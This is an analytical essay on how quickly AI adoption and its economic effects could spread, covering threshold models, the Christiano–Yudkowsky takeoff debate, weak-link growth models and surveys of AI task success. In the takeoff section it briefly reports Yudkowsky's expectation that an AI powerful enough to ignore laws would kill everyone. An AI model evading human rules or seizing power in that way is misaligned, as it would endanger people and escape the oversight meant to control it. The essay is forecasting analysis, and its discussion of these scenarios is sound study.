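A worker who uses a chatbot to draft a report gets the draft sooner whether or not anyone else has a chatbot, so complementarity doesn't affect when she adopts. In some solitary uses, the gain shrinks as others adopt. For example, an AI-polished cover letter helps a job applicant stand out when few people have one, but not when every letter is equally good.

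## The case that one general AI model brings many uses forward together

Users may adopt AI at the same time even if they gain nothing from each other's adoption. When an AI company releases a better model, programmers, lawyers and clerks can all start using it on the same day.

Breeders had to adapt hybrid corn to one region at a time, and manufacturers had to adapt the tractor to one kind of work at a time. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, so the same model can write code, summarise contracts or sort invoices. A company that has built a product on a model, such as a research tool for law firms, can often switch to a new version of the model by changing a line or two of code.

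People who expect AI to arrive everywhere at once often conflate a driver that reaches everyone, thresholds that are high or low together, and sudden jumps in capability. These have very different effects on how gradual adoption is.

### A shared release date isn't a shared adoption date

A common driver doesn't by itself make users adopt at around the same time. The basic threshold model already assumes that every improvement reaches all users immediately, and in the earlier example, with a spread of 2 and capability growth of 0.5 a year, adoption still takes about ten years to rise from 10% to 90%.

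A general model does remove the wait for a version suited to each trade. Suppose developers had to build a separate AI system for each trade, and finished them at dates with a standard deviation of four years. Differences in thresholds also give adoption dates a standard deviation of s/g, or four years. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up to 32, which gives a combined standard deviation of 5.7 years and a 10–90 time of 14.5 years. With a single model for all trades, the 10–90 time falls to 10.3 years.

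A single model shortens the 10–90 time much more if thresholds are close together. With a spread of 0.5, the 10–90 time would be 10.6 years with separate systems and 2.6 years with a single model. The spread of thresholds therefore matters more with general models, because staggered development no longer draws out adoption among users with similar thresholds.

### Thresholds with a common part

Forecasters don't know how reliable AI must be before firms will let it work unsupervised. If the answer turns out to be "not very", then law firms, insurers and accountants may all have lower thresholds than expected. A simple way to represent this is

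threshold = average + common part + own part.

The common part is the same for every user but unknown in advance. The own part reflects a firm's particular clients, records and regulators. Let s² be the total variance and r the share of it that is common. Whatever value the common part takes, it moves all the thresholds together, so the spread between users comes only from their own parts:

10–90 time = 2.56 s √(1 − r) / g

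standard deviation of the halfway date = s √r / g.

Here are the results for s = 2 and g = 0.5.

| Common share of the variance | 10–90 time (years) | Uncertainty in the halfway date (standard deviation, years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Correlation makes adoption faster and its timing harder to predict. But because of the square root, the correlation has to be high to make much difference. Even when half of the variance is common, adoption takes more than seven years.

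An average forecast can hide how quickly adoption will rise. Suppose 75% of the variance is common to all uses, and a forecaster averages over the possible values of the common part. Her average curve takes 10.3 years to rise from 10% to 90% adoption, although she is certain that the actual curve will take 5.1 years. In the year for which she predicts 10% adoption, there is a 55% chance that actual adoption will be below 1% and a 7% chance that it will be above 50%. Griliches's national curve for hybrid corn was flatter than the state curves for a similar reason, but it combined states that all existed, while only one of the forecaster's possible futures will happen.

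The formula works only if s includes the uncertainty common to all users. If a researcher has measured how far apart real firms' thresholds are, that measurement already excludes the common part, and multiplying by √(1 − r) would remove it a second time.

Correlated abilities don't guarantee similar adoption thresholds. Even if AI improves at law and medicine at the same rate, hospitals will adopt it later than law firms if they need a model ten times as capable.

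### When capability jumps

If capability jumps by D, the share of users who cross their thresholds at once is

F(C + D) − F(C).

If thresholds follow a bell-shaped distribution, this share is largest when the jump is centred on the median. The table uses the same example, with s = 2 and g = 0.5.

| Size of jump, in spreads | Rise in capability | Ordinary progress it replaces | Users who cross at once |
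|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5-fold | 10 months | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.7-fold | 2 years | 20% |
| 1 | 7.4-fold | 4 years | 38% |
| 2 | 55-fold | 8 years | 68% |

If a company released one model a year, each containing a year's progress, adoption would rise in yearly steps instead of along a smooth curve. Each step would take no more than about 10% of users past their thresholds, and the whole rise would take as long as before. A jump in capability makes adoption abrupt only if it is large compared with the spread of thresholds and comes when many users are close to theirs. A jump of one spread that starts two and a half spreads below the median takes only 6% of users past their thresholds.

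A jump takes more users past their thresholds when correlation is high. If three quarters of the variance is common, a jump that would otherwise have moved 20% of users can move 38%, because their thresholds are closer together. Slow installation delays the effect on adoption. If firms that would gain from AI switch at the slow rate used earlier (k = 0.2), even the larger shift of 38% raises adoption by only about 7 percentage points in the first year.

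Users can see a jump even when research advances steadily. If a company improves a model for two years before releasing it, the public gets two years' progress in a day.

### Christiano's slightly worse AI

People have long argued about how large the jumps could be during AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double.

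His main reason was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, a competitor could have made enormous profits by spending half as much on a weaker system six months earlier, so competition would lead companies to build the weaker systems first.

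In a 2021 online exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that a slightly worse version usually exists but denied that it has a slightly smaller effect. For example, no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, changed little, while AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. The second version met many potential users' thresholds for adoption, after the first had met almost none.

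Yudkowsky's argument about generality is the most relevant to whether many uses arrive together. Evolution selected early humans for abilities such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological machinery but can do none of this. He concluded, "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once." If he is right, one underlying ability serves law, engineering and medicine, and their technical thresholds are close together on the scale that matters.

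Christiano answered that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, so a small change could reveal a lot of unused potential. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will make such gains as soon as they can. This is a good reason to doubt the chimpanzee comparison as a guide to timing, but it does little to weaken the claim that a single ability can serve many trades. The spread of language models has since made that claim much easier to believe.

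They also disagreed about where breakthroughs come from. Christiano attributed the sudden progress in the board game Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected fewer surprises once companies were spending heavily on every promising approach. Yudkowsky thought the important approach is often one that few people are funding, as when the Wright brothers built an aeroplane while others spent far more on other ways to travel. On his view, heavy investment in AI would make a large jump less likely only if some of it went to that approach.

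### Rules that keep weaker AI out of the economy

Christiano expected the time needed to deploy AI to shrink in stages. Existing AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI in between should take an intermediate time. In the earlier delay equation, k would rise as AI improved.

Yudkowsky, like those who expect slow change, blamed most of the delay on laws and bureaucracy. Perfect translation software wouldn't let more people work abroad, for example, because language isn't the only thing stopping them. But he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules, and he expected that AI to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten reports that he seriously thought this might happen before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car.

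Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment as places where AI could raise output, and said it was unlikely that every country would block them. This seems right for AI's effect on the world as a whole, but less so for any one country, where a single law can hold back an entire industry.

The two positions overlap. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also told Yudkowsky that one was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. AI capability would have risen smoothly in the meantime, and the sudden change would come from putting that accumulated capability to use.

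Even Christiano's smooth progress might fail his own test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest, and points out that the AI part can grow steadily for years before it is big enough to matter. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by 3% in the first year, then by 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142% in the following years. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, total output rises by only about two thirds. If the AI part tripled each year instead, the four-year doubling would come first. So the result of the test depends at least as much on how fast the AI part grows as on whether it jumps.

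### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The two men spent much of the exchange looking for something to bet on. The table gives the clearest differences they found.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI coding tools | Perhaps under $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would be very surprising |
| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars, largely in hope of profit | Rapid growth only if AI can make huge profits that regulators don't block |
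| A year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, and a point in Christiano's favour if it happened |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Under 8% | Over 16% |

Revenue from AI coding tools grew far faster than Christiano guessed. On his growth path, it would have reached about $250 million a year by May 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue from all its products was then close to $45 billion a year. If even a twentieth of that came from programming, Anthropic's coding revenue alone would be about nine times his figure for all coding tools. Yudkowsky had ruled out so little that almost any result would have fit his view.

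Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calls this ten times faster, comparing growth of 800% a year with an annualised 8,000%. On a logarithmic scale, a fairer comparison for compound growth, the rate only doubled, from 2.2 to 4.4 a year. That is still a remarkable acceleration, and it might mean that AI had become capable enough for many users to adopt it. But a company's sales also rise when it wins customers from rivals or when existing customers use more, so they can't show how many users had crossed their adoption thresholds. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing.

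Christiano was closer than Yudkowsky on investment. Yudkowsky had said that trillions of dollars in AI investment, with revenues to match, sounded close to impossible on his view. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, though the company had $131 billion on hand and will have to pay for most of that computing power later, and the revenues Yudkowsky described are still a long way off.

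World GDP has not yet grown by 10% in a year. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would keep AI's effect small, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who gave no early date. When he later proposed a bet on growth, he gave more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years above 10% at some point before 2045. Slow installation of AI would also hold growth down, with or without regulation, so the GDP figures so far hardly help us choose between their views.

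Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. Christiano recorded their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and wrote that an early gold medal for an AI might raise his own chance of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, though perhaps not under the exact conditions of the bet. A commenter on Christiano's post who had been on the jury of a similar contest had thought a specialised program might reach a gold-level score if that year's problems suited it. The companies used experimental language models instead, which supports the idea that general systems can take over specialised work.

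The IMO medal is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in AI ability than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medal had a sharp threshold, and steadily improving models crossed it in a year when the problems suited them. Many of AI's seemingly sudden arrivals in other fields may have happened the same way.

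### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a United States government order unintentionally provided a small test of what happens when many uses lose a model they share. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

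No one could have withdrawn hybrid corn or the tractor like this. A farmer who had bought a tractor kept it, whatever happened to the manufacturer. Firms that rent AI from a few companies can all lose the same model in an evening. Sharing a model lets programmers and lawyers start using AI at the same time, but it also means that a single decision can cut them all off.

The suspension can't show how much the economy depended on these models, however. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a small group because of fears about hacking, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Even if Fable 5 had carried many firms past their thresholds, fewer than 1% of them would have adopted AI in three days at the fast rate of k = 1. People who already used Anthropic's products could switch to the new model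 much faster, but that wouldn't add to the number of adopters.

Users could also turn to Anthropic's other models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Fable 5 had beaten on the major benchmarks, according to *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026). The only uses that had to stop were those with capability thresholds between the best remaining model and Fable 5. A programmer who had switched from an older Claude model on Tuesday could go back to it on Friday and keep working.

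The slower growth in Anthropic's sales that Mowshowitz noted isn't good evidence that the suspension did harm either. Almost all of the suspension's nineteen days fell in the second quarter, and the slowdown came in the third.

The order might have a more lasting effect on thresholds themselves. A bank in Frankfurt that saw the order cut off foreign users may now want a second supplier, or a model it can run on its own computers, before it lets AI handle anything important. That would raise its threshold, and the same concern would raise those of many other firms outside the United States at the same time.

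## The case that tasks still done by people delay the effect on output

A bank that used AI wherever it could would still need people for the rest, so its output might rise much less than its use of AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo generalized from this in a late 2021 online debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Ngo didn't expect many sharp thresholds in AI's impact, because at any point people will be filling the gaps in its abilities. If AI learns to read X-rays, for example, a hospital's doctors still examine and treat the patients. If it then learns to plan treatments, the doctors do a little less. The hospital becomes more efficient each time, but people still do much of the work.

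This fitted Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay near its usual rate until AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Before then, he thought, companies would build mostly human businesses in which AI did one part of the work, and would be content with the profits. Ngo's argument is convincing while gaps remain, but it doesn't show that the effect will still be gradual when the last gaps close. That depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold back output.

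### Output with weak links

A weak link is a task that holds down total output because the other tasks can't replace it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines wouldn't have prevented.

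Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. Leaving aside differences in importance between tasks, their formula for output is

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so output stays finite unless every task becomes unlimited.

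The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5, where both exponents equal −1:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ).

Suppose every yᵢ starts at 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes a share m of the tasks free and unlimited, while people carry on with the others exactly as before. The free tasks now contribute nothing to the average and each of the others still contributes 1, so

Y = 1 / (1 − m).

Output doubles when AI does half the tasks at no cost, and rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Automating the first half of the tasks adds as much output as the economy originally produced, while going from 98% to 99% adds fifty times that amount.

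Adoption can therefore be smooth while its effect on output is not. In the earlier example with a spread of 2 and capability growth of 0.5 a year, adoption takes 10.3 years to go from 10% to 90%. If the adopters are tasks, and each becomes free when AI reaches its threshold, output grows like this:

| Share of tasks automated | Years taken | Rise in output | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
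| 10% to 50% | 5.1 | 1.8-fold | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 5.1 | 5-fold | 37% |
| 90% to 99% | 4.2 | 10-fold | 73% |

In the last period, adoption rises by only nine percentage points in more than four years and would seem on a chart to be levelling off, but output grows faster than ever.

A small difference in the ceiling on adoption, barely visible on an adoption chart, also makes a large difference to output. If automation stops at 95% of tasks, output ends up 20 times as high as at the start, and if it stops at 99%, 100 times as high. Few forecasters could predict which of those ceilings would apply.

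### Where the workers go, and how much the machines can do

The example assumes that people whose tasks become free don't take up any other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and spread themselves evenly, each of those tasks would have 1/(1 − m) times as many workers. At σ = 0.5, output would then be 1/(1 − m)². (For other elasticities, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ).)

The example also assumes that machines can do unlimited amounts of every task they take over. Suppose instead that they do ten times as much of each one as people did. The table compares output in the four cases, with output starting at 1.

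| Share of tasks automated | Unlimited machines, workers stay | Unlimited machines, workers move | Tenfold machines, workers stay | Tenfold machines, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 10.1 |

Moving workers raises output at every stage, and most near the end. But retraining a translator as an electrician takes time, so the economy might start near the "workers stay" figures and take years to approach the figures for when workers move. Slow retraining would then delay the effect on output even after firms had adopted AI.

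A limited supply of machines can eliminate the late surge in output. In the last column, output hardly rises after 90% because the machines themselves have become the weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe a related effect, capital depletion, in which a fixed stock of machines is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. A steep final rise therefore requires enough chips, power stations and robots, as well as AI that can do the last few tasks.

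A single job can follow the same pattern as the economy. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. By contrast, Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall if AI takes over all of their tasks.

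New tasks could also delay the surge. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a GPS-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They warn that adding tasks to an economy of weak links could easily reduce output. Suppose AI makes 99 of 100 tasks free, but the economy adds nine new ones that need people and matter as much as the old ones. With σ = 0.5 and the same number of people on each human task as before, output rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But people would presumably take on such tasks only for something they valued, so they may be better off than they would seem from output alone.

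### What Jones and Tonetti expect

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in a draft from January 2026 and lowered it to 0.3 in March. In both versions they considered what would happen if AI supplied unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50% at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from a later article by Jones, in which replacing half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by 19%. That result corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

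In all these calculations, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they instead moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, and the existing machines did not change, the gain at 0.3 would be about 48%. This is much larger, though still modest for an economy where thinking has become free.

The case for a low elasticity rests partly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on the elasticity. It also rests on the history of computing. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

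Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the share of tasks done by people halves about every 40 years.

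These estimates are uncertain. With the original figures, machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must stop applying before then.)

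In the simulation based on the historical pattern, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines will eventually do every task. If they will, growth explodes in the long run. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Decades of ordinary growth therefore wouldn't show which path the economy was on.

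Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer need human labour. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and looking after confused patients at night. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, a trend from single-purpose machines is a poor guide to systems that can learn almost anything.

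This applies the argument about general models to the last tasks to be automated. If a single kind of robot could rewire houses and care for patients, those tasks would have similar thresholds, and the last tasks where human work limits output could be automated within a few years. However, the post's main evidence comes from cognitive tasks, and extending it to physical work is a forecast. Bayesian Investor also expects other limits, such as energy, to hold growth back after 2030.

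The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones also concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly!"

### Growth as the last bottleneck disappears

The worked examples so far have automation raising the level of output, but it can also raise the growth rate, because machines can help make more machines. Latham-Proença (2026) explains this in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. While people still do some tasks, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are too few people to work alongside it. This effect weakens as the human share of tasks shrinks. Once it disappears,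 doubling the machines doubles output, and part of that output becomes more machines.

Growth then depends on how much machines produce, how much of it the economy reinvests and how fast machines wear out. Latham-Proença takes the figure for full automation from Korinek and Suh. In their scenario, $2 of machines produce $1 of output a year, the economy reinvests 56% of output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year:

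growth = 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18% a year.

The note connects this to today's growth of about 2% with a simple curve:

g + 5% = (2% + 5%)^(1 − u) × (18% + 5%)^u,

where g is yearly growth and u is the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over. The 5% is an allowance for machines wearing out.

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 25% | 4.4% |
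| 50% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 18% |

Each quarter of the tasks adds more growth than the one before, but the last quarter adds only about two and a half times as much as the first. This rise is much more gradual than the late surge in the weak-link example, partly because the note uses an elasticity of 1, so tasks replace one another more easily, and partly because Latham-Proença chose the curve for simplicity rather than deriving it from the model. The note is therefore more useful for explaining why growth might be so high once the last bottleneck is gone than for judging how suddenly growth would rise.

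Latham-Proença acknowledges that there is no useful estimate of how much work AI will eventually take over. Richer customers may spend more on things they value because a person provides them, such as care, teaching or live performance. If, for such reasons, people kept doing half of the tasks they do today, growth would stop rising at 7.7%.

### What firms report so far

Company surveys show that use of AI has spread much faster than its effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity.

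The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, however, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Light use may be enough to explain why so much adoption has had so little effect, though weak links or the early dip of the productivity J-curve could also explain it. The executives spent an hour and a half a week using AI. If it let them do three hours' work in that time, they would gain an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, or less than 4%, even if the extra work was as valuable as the rest. The weak-link model depends on the share of tasks that AI does, but a firm counts as an adopter whether that share is 1% or 90%. If 69%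 of tasks were free, output in the model would have more than tripled at σ = 0.5.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports the results of a US Census Bureau survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. 95.7% of businesses said that AI hadn't changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

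The answers about tasks fit Ngo's view that people work around AI's limits. Among firms that used AI, 44% said it had supplemented or improved work an employee already did, 10% said it had taken over a task from an employee, and 11% said it did something nobody had done before. Most adopters (64%) had changed nothing else about the business to use it. These results are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he expected little effect at this stage.

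There are signs of deeper use. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But only about a tenth of adopters were firms where AI had taken over any tasks, and only about a fifth of all firms were adopters, so the 7.1% is roughly one American firm in 700.

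## How widely AI's thresholds are spread compared with the speed of its progress

People who accept the threshold model can still disagree about whether AI's effect will be gradual or sudden if they expect different ratios of the spread of thresholds to the yearly rise in capability (s/g). This ratio sets the 10–90 time.

Nobody has measured how widely firms' adoption thresholds are spread relative to the speed of AI progress. The closest evidence comes from tests of how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths and how fast its success rate is rising.

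### Sixty thousand ratings of AI's work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test, distinguishes two ways AI might improve. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, and then the same happens with longer tasks. In a rising tide, it gradually gets better at tasks of every length.

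The researchers started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. They kept the tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, a little under two thirds of the total. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

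The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Task length had surprisingly little effect on AI's success rate. Mertens and colleagues measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale 50% is 0, 60% is 0.4, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In half of the 22 job families, they couldn't detect any effect of length.

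Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. (Larger models, by contrast, had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.)

### Fast doubling and slow success

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That sounds like a crashing wave, but it comes from the same equation as the slow rise in success. For the best models of each period, they estimate

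log-odds of success = constant + 0.411 × years − 0.308 × log₁₀(length).

For tasks of a given length, going from 10% to 90% success means gaining 4.39 in log-odds, which takes 10.7 years at 0.411 a year. But the log-odds fall by only 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length, so a year's improvement offsets an increase of 0.411/0.308, or 1.33, powers of ten. The task length AI can handle at a constant success rate therefore grows about 22-fold a year, doubling every 2.7 months.

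Doubling times can be misleading, as the results for the strictest standard show. The length of task on which models produced superior work at a given rate doubled every 1.6 months, which suggests even faster progress. But the share of answers that fell short of that standard took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, while the share that fell short of being usable took 2.2 to 2.8 years. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by success rates.

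METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has popularised the measure based on length. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Mertens and colleagues estimate the slope in METR's data at −1.08, so making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 34%. The table combines the two slopes with three doubling times. Its last column gives the delay before AI does as well on 25-hour tasks as it does on half-hour ones. The middle 80% of the survey's ratings fall between those two lengths.

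| Doubling time of task length | 10% to 90% success, survey slope | 10% to 90% success, METR slope | Delay from half-hour to 25-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 months | 10.7 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 4 months | 15.8 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 7 months | 27.6 years | 7.9 years | 3.3 years |

When the slope is flat, therefore, success on tasks of any one length rises slowly, but long tasks reach a given success rate only a little later than short ones. If every firm required the same success rate, differences in task length would then hardly smooth adoption.

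### Reliable on some tasks, or unreliable on all

A 60% success rate on 90-minute tasks could mean that AI reliably does six in ten of them and always fails at the rest. In that case, each task has its own threshold, and the rise in success over time is the threshold model's adoption curve, which takes 10.7 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is almost the same as in the earlier example with a spread of 2 and capability growth of 0.5 a year.

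It could also mean that AI succeeds at each of these tasks six times out of ten. In that case the tasks hardly differ, and if a firm needs 90% reliability, nearly all its text tasks would become suitable for AI at about the same time. Adoption would be gradual only if firms differed in how much error they could accept.

The ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. Each worker rated one answer from each of five models, so the ratings don't show how often a model would succeed if it tried the same task again. Length and release date together explain only about 2% of the variation in which answers passed. The rest might come from the task, the rater's taste or luck.

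If firms differ in how much error they accept, some may adopt AI long after others. The next table extends the survey's equation to show when the best models would reach various success rates.

| Required success rate | Half-hour task | 25-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| 80% | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| 99% | Early 2034 | Summer 2035 |

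A marketing department that accepts one bad draft in five would switch to AI nearly eight years before an insurer that needs 99% of its claims handled correctly. The delay between short and long tasks is only 15 months. On these figures, smoothing depends much more on how widely firms' standards vary than on how widely their tasks do. The later dates assume that models keep improving at the survey's rate, which Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

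AI's success rate varies less across job families than one might expect, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the parts of those jobs that a language model could help with). At the survey's rate of progress, that difference amounts to about two years of improvement.

### Why software tasks look different

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why METR's slope is four times as steep as theirs. METR's data include tasks that take only a few seconds, which AI almost never fails, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers might have misjudged how long the survey tasks take, which would flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right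 answers, such as finding a particular bug, whereas a memo or a lesson plan can be good in many ways.

METR's curve isn't equally steep everywhere, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

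In the threshold model, this is a hump in the distribution. Software tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes have similar thresholds, so steadily improving AI became able to do them at nearly the same time. Someone who watched only the time horizon would have seen progress suddenly accelerate, then slow down once AI had passed the hump.

The speed of METR's trend is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, this error would shift the dates when AI reaches each horizon by about five months, without changing the gaps between them.

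### What a passing grade leaves out

Careless ratings could make progress seem slower than it was, because a rater who answers at random gives good and bad models the same scores on average. The survey has some evidence of this. Across all 41 models, log-odds rose by 0.41 a year among raters who passed all four attention checks and by 0.34 among those who failed one. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one. If three in ten ratings were coin tosses, the true rise on 90-minute tasks would be from about 64% to 80%, and the 10–90 time would be 6.5 years instead of 10.7.

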